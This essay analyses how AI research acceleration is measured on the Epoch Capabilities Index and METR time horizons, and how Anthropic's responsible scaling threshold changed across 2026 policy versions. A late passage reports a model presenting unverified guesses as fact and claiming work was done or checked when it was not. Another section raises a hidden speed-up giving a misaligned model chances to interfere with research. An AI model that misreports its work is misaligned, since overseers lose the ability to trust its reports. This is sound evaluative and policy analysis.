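"Two years of progress in one" counts years instead of points or hours, but this avoids the problem only if the same progress has been timed twice. If one developer took two years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took one, the second was twice as fast on any scale. But the frontier is always reaching new levels, and there is no record of how long those took at the old rate, so an assessor has to extend the old trend and work out when it would have reached them.

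The result of extending the old trend depends on the scale. In the table, the horizon rises from 4 hours to 16 in the second year. That is one year of progress if the old trend was two doublings a year, but four years of progress if it was three hours a year.

### What could make equal steps equal progress

*General capability*, a forum post on this problem, compares the ECI with IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps. The comparison is fair because the equal steps in Epoch's scores also come from an assumption, that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A good fit cannot show that one step represents as much progress as another.

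One possible justification is that equal steps on the index require equal multiples of effective compute. This holds if capability rises with the logarithm of training computation, as Ho and colleagues assumed in the work that underlies the index. But their Llama results suggest that the multiple differs from one family of models to another.

The time horizon has a more natural unit, since an hour of work means something outside the test. But each doubling is not necessarily equally important. METR points out that doubling the horizon does not double the work AI can automate, because the remaining failures are probably more complex and take people longer to fix. Tasks that take people months also usually involve collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

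The doubling time for task length could also shorten without any acceleration in underlying progress. An AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If models' underlying capability improves steadily toward that point, each doubling of the horizon must eventually take less time than the last. METR has little data on when this effect might begin.

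The best practical argument for the logarithmic scale is that it predicts well. For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than growth by a constant number of hours. Someone planning safety work around that trend would be unprepared if progress departed from it, whatever the steps on the scale mean. I think this is enough to justify a threshold that warns of unexpectedly fast progress. It is a weaker basis for the exact number two, because the trend is a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, which METR chose partly because it makes the trend straight.

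Evidence of acceleration would be stronger if different scales agreed. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests all show faster progress since reasoning models arrived. The three are not fully independent, since they all lean towards programming and mathematics. The size of the acceleration also differs between them. When Epoch fitted a single break to METR's data, it found an acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024, less than half of what it found on the ECI.

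### How dates, models and frontiers change the result

The best score on the ECI stays flat between record-breaking releases, so the measured pace depends on the start date. GPT-5 scored 150 on 7 August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, a rise of 14.9 points a year. GPT-5 still held the record on 29 September 2025, and measuring from that date gives 18 points a year, a fifth more, from the same two scores. Fitting a line through many releases reduces this effect but doesn't remove it when there are only a few points after the break in the trend.

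The rate also depends on whether it is measured for the world's best model or for one company's. On that same 29 September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best model at the time, which scored 146.9. Between then and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best score rose by 22 points a year. Anthropic started about 3 points behind the world's best model and ended in the lead, so part of its progress was catching up.

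METR faced this problem when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's version of the ECI and placed the break in October 2025. Globaia's summary gives slopes of about 15 points a year before the break and 29 after it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the resulting speed-up as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

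Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the same data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case its own record exaggerates the acceleration and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the earlier pace look faster than it was and the 1.4 estimate too low. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

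Estimates depend partly on whether they include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could plausibly show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

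A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a developer normally gains 15 points a year and a new method adds 7 points once. In the year of the jump, the developer gains 22 points and appears to be moving about 1.5 times as fast. Over two years, it gains 37 points, and the apparent speed-up falls to about 1.2 times. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration may instead build up gradually, in which case no single break date describes it well.

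METR's horizons are even less suited to measuring progress over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR says its errors are correlated between models, so comparisons are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But it also sees little point in distinguishing a model from one that is 10 or 20 per cent ahead.

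The table collects the speed-ups for the different choices.

| Scale and models | Periods compared | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, world's best models | Before and after April 2024 | 1.9 |
| ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | From March 2023 and from September 2024 | 2.2 |
| Time horizon, Epoch's fit | Before and after October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Time horizon, original tasks | Since 2019 and since 2024 | 1.8 |
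| Time horizon, new tasks | Since 2019 and since 2024 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, its own models | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, all developers | Before and after October 2025 | 1.4 |

The last two rows measure a later change, so they can't confirm the others. Their starting pace of about 15 points a year is already the faster pace that followed the 2024 break. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later speed-up was a return to normal.

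### Why progress sped up in 2024

Epoch's main explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning after the main training run, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering and to use more computation for each answer. Epoch doesn't try to separate the effects of these changes.

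Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier part of the data and checked how well each predicted the scores of models released over the next six months. Across the three measures that showed an acceleration, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the initial jump was nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the older models' pace. Several curves that speed up smoothly predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish that the change was abrupt.

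The timing doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Epoch's best estimate for the bend in the ECI is five months before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and its 90 per cent interval ends in August. The method may be responsible, because it fits two lines that have to meet. They can't represent a sudden jump in September and can only approximate one by steepening earlier. The bend in METR's data, in October 2024, fits the explanation better.

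In its September update, Epoch also groups models loosely, counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model for simplicity. From March 2025 onwards, it is therefore comparing older models with newer ones, and any other improvements in that time are attributed to reasoning.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Developers have not focused on this setting in recent reinforcement learning, so the result is what one would expect if such training caused the speed-up elsewhere. This evidence is weak, though, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

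Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and these are also the easiest tasks to turn into benchmarks. METR notes that developers can train on any task a computer can grade, which makes it hard to design such tests without overstating how useful models are in practice. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, so a doubling in the rate of progress confined to mathematics and programming could meet it on the ECI but not on a broader measure.

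## Anthropic's move to a rate without AI help

In its February 2026 threshold, Anthropic compared AI progress with progress in 2018–2024. In April it replaced this period with the rate at which AI would be progressing if AI systems contributed little to AI research, a rate nobody can observe. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI's contributions became significant. These changes can either nearly double the pace needed to cross the threshold or let a model cross it when progress has barely sped up.

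### Three versions in under five months

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research, which is easier to evaluate and could bring on the other dangers quickly. The threshold's description stayed the same from February to July, but Anthropic kept revising the test for whether a model meets it.

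In version 3.0, the test was a single sentence about compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic called its "working operationalization".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a "dramatic acceleration". This requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continued, "could lead to even greater acceleration".

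In its public log, Anthropic called this revision minor and clarified the unit of progress, without explaining why it had removed the years 2018–2024. But in the changelog at the back of the policy, it acknowledged making "some substantive changes" to better reflect its underlying intent.

The April test is harder than February's if the rate of progress without AI help has risen since 2024, and easier if it has fallen. More chips and researchers could have raised the rate, while a slowing supply of chips or running out of easy discoveries could have lowered it.

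Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, progress must be double the rate expected without AI help and also double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions. A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations. Anthropic also tightened the third part of the test, which now requires that a continuing trend seem likely to bring greater acceleration, rather than only that it could.

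Both July changes make the acceleration route harder. Anything that meets the July test also meets the April one, but not the reverse.

According to the changelog, Anthropic added the comparison because people discussing the policy had asked whether a model would cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not. If other causes kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, the best forecast might be that the pace would stay the same. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

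Versions 3.2 and 3.3, of April and May, changed other parts of the policy. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest.

### Ninefold, 81-fold and the productivity of researchers

Both versions explain "double" with the footnote in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so that 9-fold growth becomes 81-fold.

The ninefold figure illustrates the arithmetic and does not replace the 35-fold estimate of 2024. Anthropic introduces it with "for example", cites nothing for it and leaves out post-training enhancements. A developer that mistook it for a new reference rate and used 81-fold as its threshold would announce a doubling when progress was 24 per cent faster than usual, because at 35-fold a year, an 81-fold rise is 1.24 years of progress.

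In the same footnote, Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Its own numbers can show why. Suppose every researcher becomes twice as productive but the chips available for experiments stay the same, and that the pace of research on methods rises with the square root of productivity. Methods then improve about 1.4 times as fast, so efficiency grows 3^1.41, or 4.7-fold, in a year. Computation still triples. Together they give

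3 × 4.7 ≈ 14

and log(14)/log(9) is about 1.2. Doubling productivity has made overall progress a fifth faster. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to improve three times as fast as usual, and under the square-root assumption that takes a ninefold rise in productivity.

Reports from inside Anthropic show a gap of this kind. According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. The square-root example would predict 2.2 from a 12-fold gain, which is close, though that may be luck. The 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and people may judge their own productivity badly. But even if staff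 overstated the gain by half, their productivity rose far more than progress did.

### Three invented cases

The table uses invented numbers to show how the rules differ. A rate of 1 is the fastest extended rate of progress before AI contributed much. For simplicity, it is also the average for the fixed period.

| Case | Rate now | Rate without AI help | Fixed period | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
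|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 1.1 | 0.5 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Extra computation speeds up progress | 2 | 1.8 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| AI doubles the pace | 2 | 1 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

When AI offsets a slowdown, progress is 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April test. But an outside observer would see progress speed up by only a tenth. Anthropic ruled out this situation in July.

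When extra computation speeds up progress, AI adds only about 11 per cent to the pace. A rule based only on speed, like the 2025 test, is still met, but a strict reader of version 3.0 could insist that the model must cause the speedup.

The wording is ambiguous when an acceleration has mixed causes, as real ones probably will. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from its use of AI. Suppose the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so the actual rate is only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. Read literally, the April and July tests are both unmet, even though the rate of progress has doubled and AI is the main reason.

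More generally, if AI accounts for a share a of the speed-up, progress has to reach

2a / (2a − 1)

times its old rate before it is double the rate without AI. At 80 per cent this is about 2.7 times. At 60 per cent it is 6 times, and at 50 per cent or less no speed-up is ever large enough, because the other causes raise the comparison rate as fast as AI pulls away from it.

Anthropic may not have meant the threshold to be this strict. If progress had to be double what it would be without AI but with every other cause still in place, AI would already have to supply half of all current progress, and the separate requirement about causes would be nearly redundant. That requirement makes more sense if "the rate we'd expect" means the old trend carried forward. On that reading, a doubling that is 80 per cent due to AI crosses the threshold. Anthropic has not explained which reading it uses, though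 the choice determines whether cases very like its own cross the threshold.

### How forecasters handle the same unobserved rate

Forecasters were using a rate without AI help before Anthropic adopted one. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tracks a fictional company's "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is the number of weeks the company would need without AI to make the research progress it makes in one week with AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it should be well below the speed-up in writing code.

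The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from growth in computation, which the multiplier doesn't affect. With a multiplier of M, overall progress is therefore (1 + M)/2 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

| Progress multiplier | Overall progress compared with the rate without AI |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 |
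| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |

A multiplier of 3 corresponds to Anthropic's April test and is close to the 2.7-fold software speed-up that follows from the 35-fold reference rate. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027. Mowshowitz judges METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic to be several months ahead of that timeline. The comparison is loose because METR's figure is relative to the past, while the scenario's multiplier is relative to a present without AI.

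The scenario's makers caution that the multiplier is relative. If research becomes harder, progress can be slow despite a high multiplier, and a field that has hit a limit will not advance at any multiplier. A company could therefore report a rising multiplier for years while its models improved at a constant rate. The April test had the same property, which Anthropic removed in July by adding an observed rate.

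The group's later model, released in December 2025, calculates the speed-up from three inputs to research progress: labour for writing code, computation for experiments, and researchers' judgment about which experiments are worth running. AI can add to the labour and improve the judgment, and the forecaster compares the resulting progress with what people would achieve alone. This method makes the assumptions visible, but the answer depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, which nobody has measured well.

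METR had more direct evidence and worked partly by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports that other explanations, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Even with access to internal data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

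Part of the difficulty is that "without AI" could mean either that Anthropic's researchers lose their AI tools tomorrow or that they never had them. If they lost the tools, they would be unusually slow for a while because they have organised their work around them, and comparing against that rate would exaggerate AI's contribution. If they had never had the tools, their models would be less advanced and some easier discoveries might remain, so they might progress faster than they could from today's frontier. Anthropic's wording fits either meaning, while the *AI 2027* multiplier is closer to the first because it compares one week's research with and without AI.

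### What the rules require on the ECI

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since, depending on the fit. Doubling the earlier rate gives 16 or 17 points a year, while doubling the later one gives about 30. So the pace required under the July rule depends mostly on whether the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came before or after AI's contributions became significant.

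| When AI's contributions became significant | Fastest earlier rate, points a year | Twice that rate | World's best models, 14 to 16 points a year | Anthropic's models since October 2025, about 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2024 | 8 | 16 to 17 | At the line or just short | Far above |
| After October 2025 | 14 to 16 | 28 to 31 | About half | About level |

The table covers only the comparison with the past. Anthropic would still have to estimate the rate without AI and judge the cause. The last column uses Anthropic's own version of the index, which may not match Epoch's point for point. The choice of column also matters. The 2025 policy specified the world's most capable model, while the 2026 versions refer only to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities".

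The phrase "three model generations" in the July footnote also leaves room for choice, but it serves to exclude short bursts of progress. Over seven weeks in early 2022, the best score rose at a rate equal to 67 points a year. If that burst counted, the threshold would be well over 130 points a year.

But over a slightly longer period, from just before that jump to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the best score rose by about 16 points in under 14 months, or roughly 14 points a year. Three models held the record in that time. If they count as three generations, the fastest earlier rate is about 14 points a year even for someone who thinks AI's help became significant in early 2024, and the threshold is about 28. This evidence is thin because it relies on the uncertain scores from before 2023, and any period that begins just before a jump will look fast.

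Anthropic's model generations can also be counted in different ways. From March 2024 to October 2025, METR's baseline period, the company went from Claude 3 through 3.5 and 3.7 to 4 and 4.5. That is three or more generations on most counts, but two if only whole numbers count. Extending the baseline back to Claude 2, in July 2023, adds nine months of slower progress. At the frontier rates above, this lowers the average to about 13 points a year and the threshold to about 26.

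### When AI's help became significant

The argument for an early date is that developers already used AI widely in 2024. Their researchers wrote code with it and used models to generate and grade training data. OpenAI's 2024 baseline for researchers' productivity includes such tools. But this use does not show that AI changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI attributes the 2024 acceleration mainly to reasoning models, and as far as is publicly known, people developed that method.

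Expert forecasts also suggest that AI's contribution was small in 2024. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. They presumably thought that AI had added even less in 2024. Their forecasts for 2026 turned out to be too low, so they may have been wrong about the earlier years as well.

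There is better evidence for late 2025. Anthropic's models began to improve faster that October, and METR thinks AI was responsible for most of the speed-up a year later. It also found that AI's share had grown over time, so something else may have set off the acceleration. At about the same time, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it wrote that this had become increasingly difficult with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

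In the most detailed record, Anthropic rates its AI research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. By then AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work.

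This scale measures who does the work, but an AI assistant that never leads a project could still save each researcher hours a day. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent is therefore better evidence that AI's role was changing quickly in 2026 than that it had been negligible before.

The evidence favours a date between late 2025 and the middle of 2026, which would put the threshold at about 30 points a year. Modest AI help before then would lower the threshold only slightly. If AI had made progress 10 per cent faster throughout 2024 and 2025, the rate without it would have been about 14 points a year instead of 15.5, and the threshold 28 instead of 31. The lower threshold of 16 or 17 is right only if AI caused nearly all of the 2024 acceleration, or if that whole period is excluded because AI contributed significantly to it.

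### Objections to the July change

Anthropic justifies the July change by arguing that a speed-up that only cancels out a slowdown is no reason to expect runaway progress. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the slowdown will last. In the first invented case, the rate is 0.5 without AI and 1.1 with it. If a chip shortage caused that slowdown and new factories brought the rate without AI back to 1, progress would jump to 2.2, provided AI still multiplied the rate by 2.2. The company would go from a nearly ordinary pace to well over the threshold. The April test would have given warning of this during the slowdown, but the July test would not.

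Anthropic could answer that its threshold also covers a doubling it expects, so it could act as soon as it learned that the chips were coming. That works if the company keeps estimating the hidden speed-up, which it has to do anyway for the other half of the test. But it has little reason to publish the estimate while observed progress is too slow to meet the threshold.

A hidden speed-up also means that AI is already doing a large part of the research. People may then understand less of how the next model was made, and a model with bad aims would have more chances to interfere. Other parts of the policy cover some of these risks. Anthropic has a separate threshold, which applies whatever the pace of progress, for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage. It gives systems used heavily inside AI companies as the most likely near-term case. A model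 that could replace the whole research staff would cross the research threshold by the other route, even if progress had not sped up. The policy does not cover the stage in between, where AI does perhaps half the work and the pace looks normal.

The opposite complaint applies to the second case, where extra computation doubles the pace. A company that needs twelve months to build its defences will be just as late if chips caused the speedup. If a threshold is meant to keep AI progress from outrunning safety work, speed alone should count, and the fixed period was a better test of that. Anthropic has in effect chosen to watch for a self-reinforcing process. More chips in one year do not by themselves bring more the year after, whereas better AI researchers might. That choice is reasonable, but its purpose is narrower than the one Anthropic gave in 2024, when it worried about advances outpacing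 its ability to evaluate risks.

Anthropic also decides for itself when AI's contributions became significant, and a later date can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged. If it concluded that AI's contributions were not significant until the autumn of 2026, its own progress since October 2025, at 29 points a year, might qualify as the fastest extended rate without AI help, and the threshold would rise to 58. That conclusion would be hard to defend after METR's findings, and Anthropic could rule it out by publishing a date with its reasons.

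The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic made its test stricter just as its models were approaching the threshold. METR thinks models from one week after the change had plausibly crossed it already. But the April wording did have the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, and Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold under the stricter test.

The July test is easier for outsiders to use in one respect. Nobody outside the company can calculate how fast progress would have been without AI help, but anyone can compare benchmark trends. If observed progress is clearly below twice the fastest earlier rate, an outsider can conclude that Anthropic has not observed the required doubling, without estimating what AI contributed. If observed progress has doubled, however, whether it meets the test depends on what caused the doubling, and most of the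 evidence about that is secret.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, has defended that secrecy. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks. He agreed with METR that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was hard to tell by how much. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its policy.

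Such a report could narrow the disagreement without revealing any methods. Anthropic would have to state the rate it expects without AI help, which period it takes the fastest earlier rate from, and whether it measures its own models or the world's best.

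## How models of 2026 were judged against the thresholds

Anthropic assesses its models against the acceleration threshold in system cards, which accompany new models, and in periodic Risk Reports. From February to September 2026, it concluded for one model after another that the threshold had not been crossed. Over the same months, it changed what it compared progress with and grew less confident in its conclusion.

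### February: a steady year

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. The policy then in force defined the threshold as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year, but the report's only evidence on the pace of progress was one entry in a table. Anthropic tracks how much more computation an older model would have needed to match a newer one. From this it estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so".

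A steady rate of progress during 2025 is not enough to determine whether the policy's threshold was met. A company that kept up the faster pace of 2024 throughout 2025 would have seen no change in its rate of progress that year, even though its rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 1.9 times the rate before the speedup. Anthropic therefore needed an estimate of that earlier rate, which the report doesn't include.

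Anthropic relied mainly on a different argument, that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate Anthropic's research. It asked 16 technical staff whether better tools were likely to let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none of them thought so. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

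METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found this evidence inadequate. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was a chance below 50 per cent, which covers both 1 per cent and 49 per cent. Five of the 16 staff had first chosen a different answer, and when Anthropic followed up with them, one never answered the question directly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) bases its agreement partly on other evidence, including months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

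METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration in progress, which could still happen if AI systems ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

### April: a bend in the trend

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published an analysis of slopes. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and several hundred benchmarks, most of them internal. It kept only the Anthropic models that had advanced the company's frontier, fitted one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three breakpoints, one at each of the three preceding models.

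The reference rate here was Anthropic's own recent trend. The company later gave the trend's slope as about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Opus 4.6, and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line. At that rate, a gain of 5.8 points would have taken about five months.

A simple calculation shows why the ratio varies so much. If the model at the breakpoint sits on the old line and Mythos Preview follows T years later, the ratio is

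1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

This gives 1.9 for a gap of six months, 2.3 for four months and 3.6 for two months. Most of the range therefore comes from spreading one jump over different lengths of time. Anthropic acknowledged it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

It nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, for four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company could not publish the details, though it shared more of them with external reviewers. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who had an idea, but they are less reliable for finding out how much sooner it worked because an AI assistant wrote the code for each experiment.

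Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measures past progress. Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to later models, so if AI had caused the bend, it was through earlier models. This is correct, but it applies to every new model. A benchmark trend cannot show what the newest model will contribute to its successors, so a verdict on that model always includes a forecast.

Third, staff productivity had not risen enough. Technical staff reported an average gain of about fourfold compared with having no AI. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

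That estimate makes it possible to work out what Anthropic was assuming. Suppose progress rises as a power ε of productivity. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles progress, then

40^ε = 2, so ε = log 2 / log 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain makes progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast. Anthropic did not publish this figure or the exponent, and the result depends on a single exponent holding over the whole range.

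Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution proved overstated when Anthropic investigated them. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model competently carrying out a person's plan. Anthropic admitted that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias, because this would miss contributions nobody had noticed.

Anthropic ran another staff survey, with 18 participants. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened in February, but this time it did not hold those discussions.

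Tests offered little help in judging Mythos Preview against the thresholds. The model made one piece of model-training code run 52 times as fast on average, and Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of skilled human work. It exceeded the top human thresholds on the automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule anything out. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those insights. They also noted that the project was unusually easy to check, unlike much AI research.

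Part of Anthropic's reasoning did not fit its own policy. Anthropic reasoned that if overall progress had not accelerated, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not causing an acceleration, so the threshold had not been met. But the April wording also covered a doubling hidden by a slowdown, when overall progress looks steady. Anthropic removed that case in July, which brought the policy into line with how it had already been applying it. This makes the timing of the change look somewhat less suspicious.

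### June to September: one jump or a faster pace

Claude Mythos 5 is the more capable model behind the general release of Claude Fable 5. In the models' June system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the historical trend line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been in April. The company interpreted this as a roughly constant rate of improvement with no further acceleration. Unpublished internal measures also showed no sustained doubling caused by AI, and results on automated tests were on trend.

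Two months is a short time to tell a constant rate from a doubled one. Anthropic's frontier would rise by about 2.3 points in two months at 13.6 points a year, and by about 4.5 at twice that rate. The verdict on pace therefore depended on a difference of about two points, and Anthropic had already described the error bars on Mythos Preview's score as quite large. The result is consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but it is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration.

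Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 41 cases in which the model presented an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. METR also tested the model and judged it probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, according to a summary on the third-party site jc-aiwiki. These findings concern the other route across the threshold, full replacement of the research staff, and a model that makes such mistakes may still save people a great deal of time.

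In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, was not close to replacing researchers, and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the logic of clearing a model because a similar one has already passed, but complains that the autonomy tests are saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". A model that doesn't advance the frontier provides no new evidence on how fast the frontier is moving.

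The August Risk Report covered events up to mid-July, a week after the stricter version of the policy took effect. Anthropic compared progress with "pre-AI-acceleration rates", as SiliconANGLE reports, and found that the pace had not doubled, though it was less confident of this than before. It thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's reported growth in capability as faster than linear.

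Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. It did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. He suspects Anthropic left out some general skills because it built the model for internal work.

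If he is right, an index of general ability could understate the kind of progress that speeds up research. The threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, so a specialised research model might barely move the index at first and then raise it sharply through the models it helps to build.

In September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI, this time for Claude Opus 5.5. This finding does not rule out a brief doubling, or one with another cause. To find otherwise, Anthropic would have needed to see progress stay at twice the reference rate over several models, and evidence that AI was responsible.

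On the company's index, the first of these would have appeared as a growing gap above the old trend line. If the pace had doubled from April onwards, the frontier would have been more than 11 points above the line in September, compared with still about 6 points after a single jump in April. The models that matter here are the most capable ones, whether or not Anthropic released them. Opus 5.5 could have been an ordinary improvement on Opus 5 while an internal model was moving further from the line.

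METR reported something close to that pattern in October. With unreleased models included, it found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. In April, Anthropic had credited people with the gains it could identify. Both accounts could be right if AI contributed little at first and more later, and METR did find that AI's share had grown.

### From agent hours to a rate of progress

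Much of the published evidence on automation concerns inputs to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in September.

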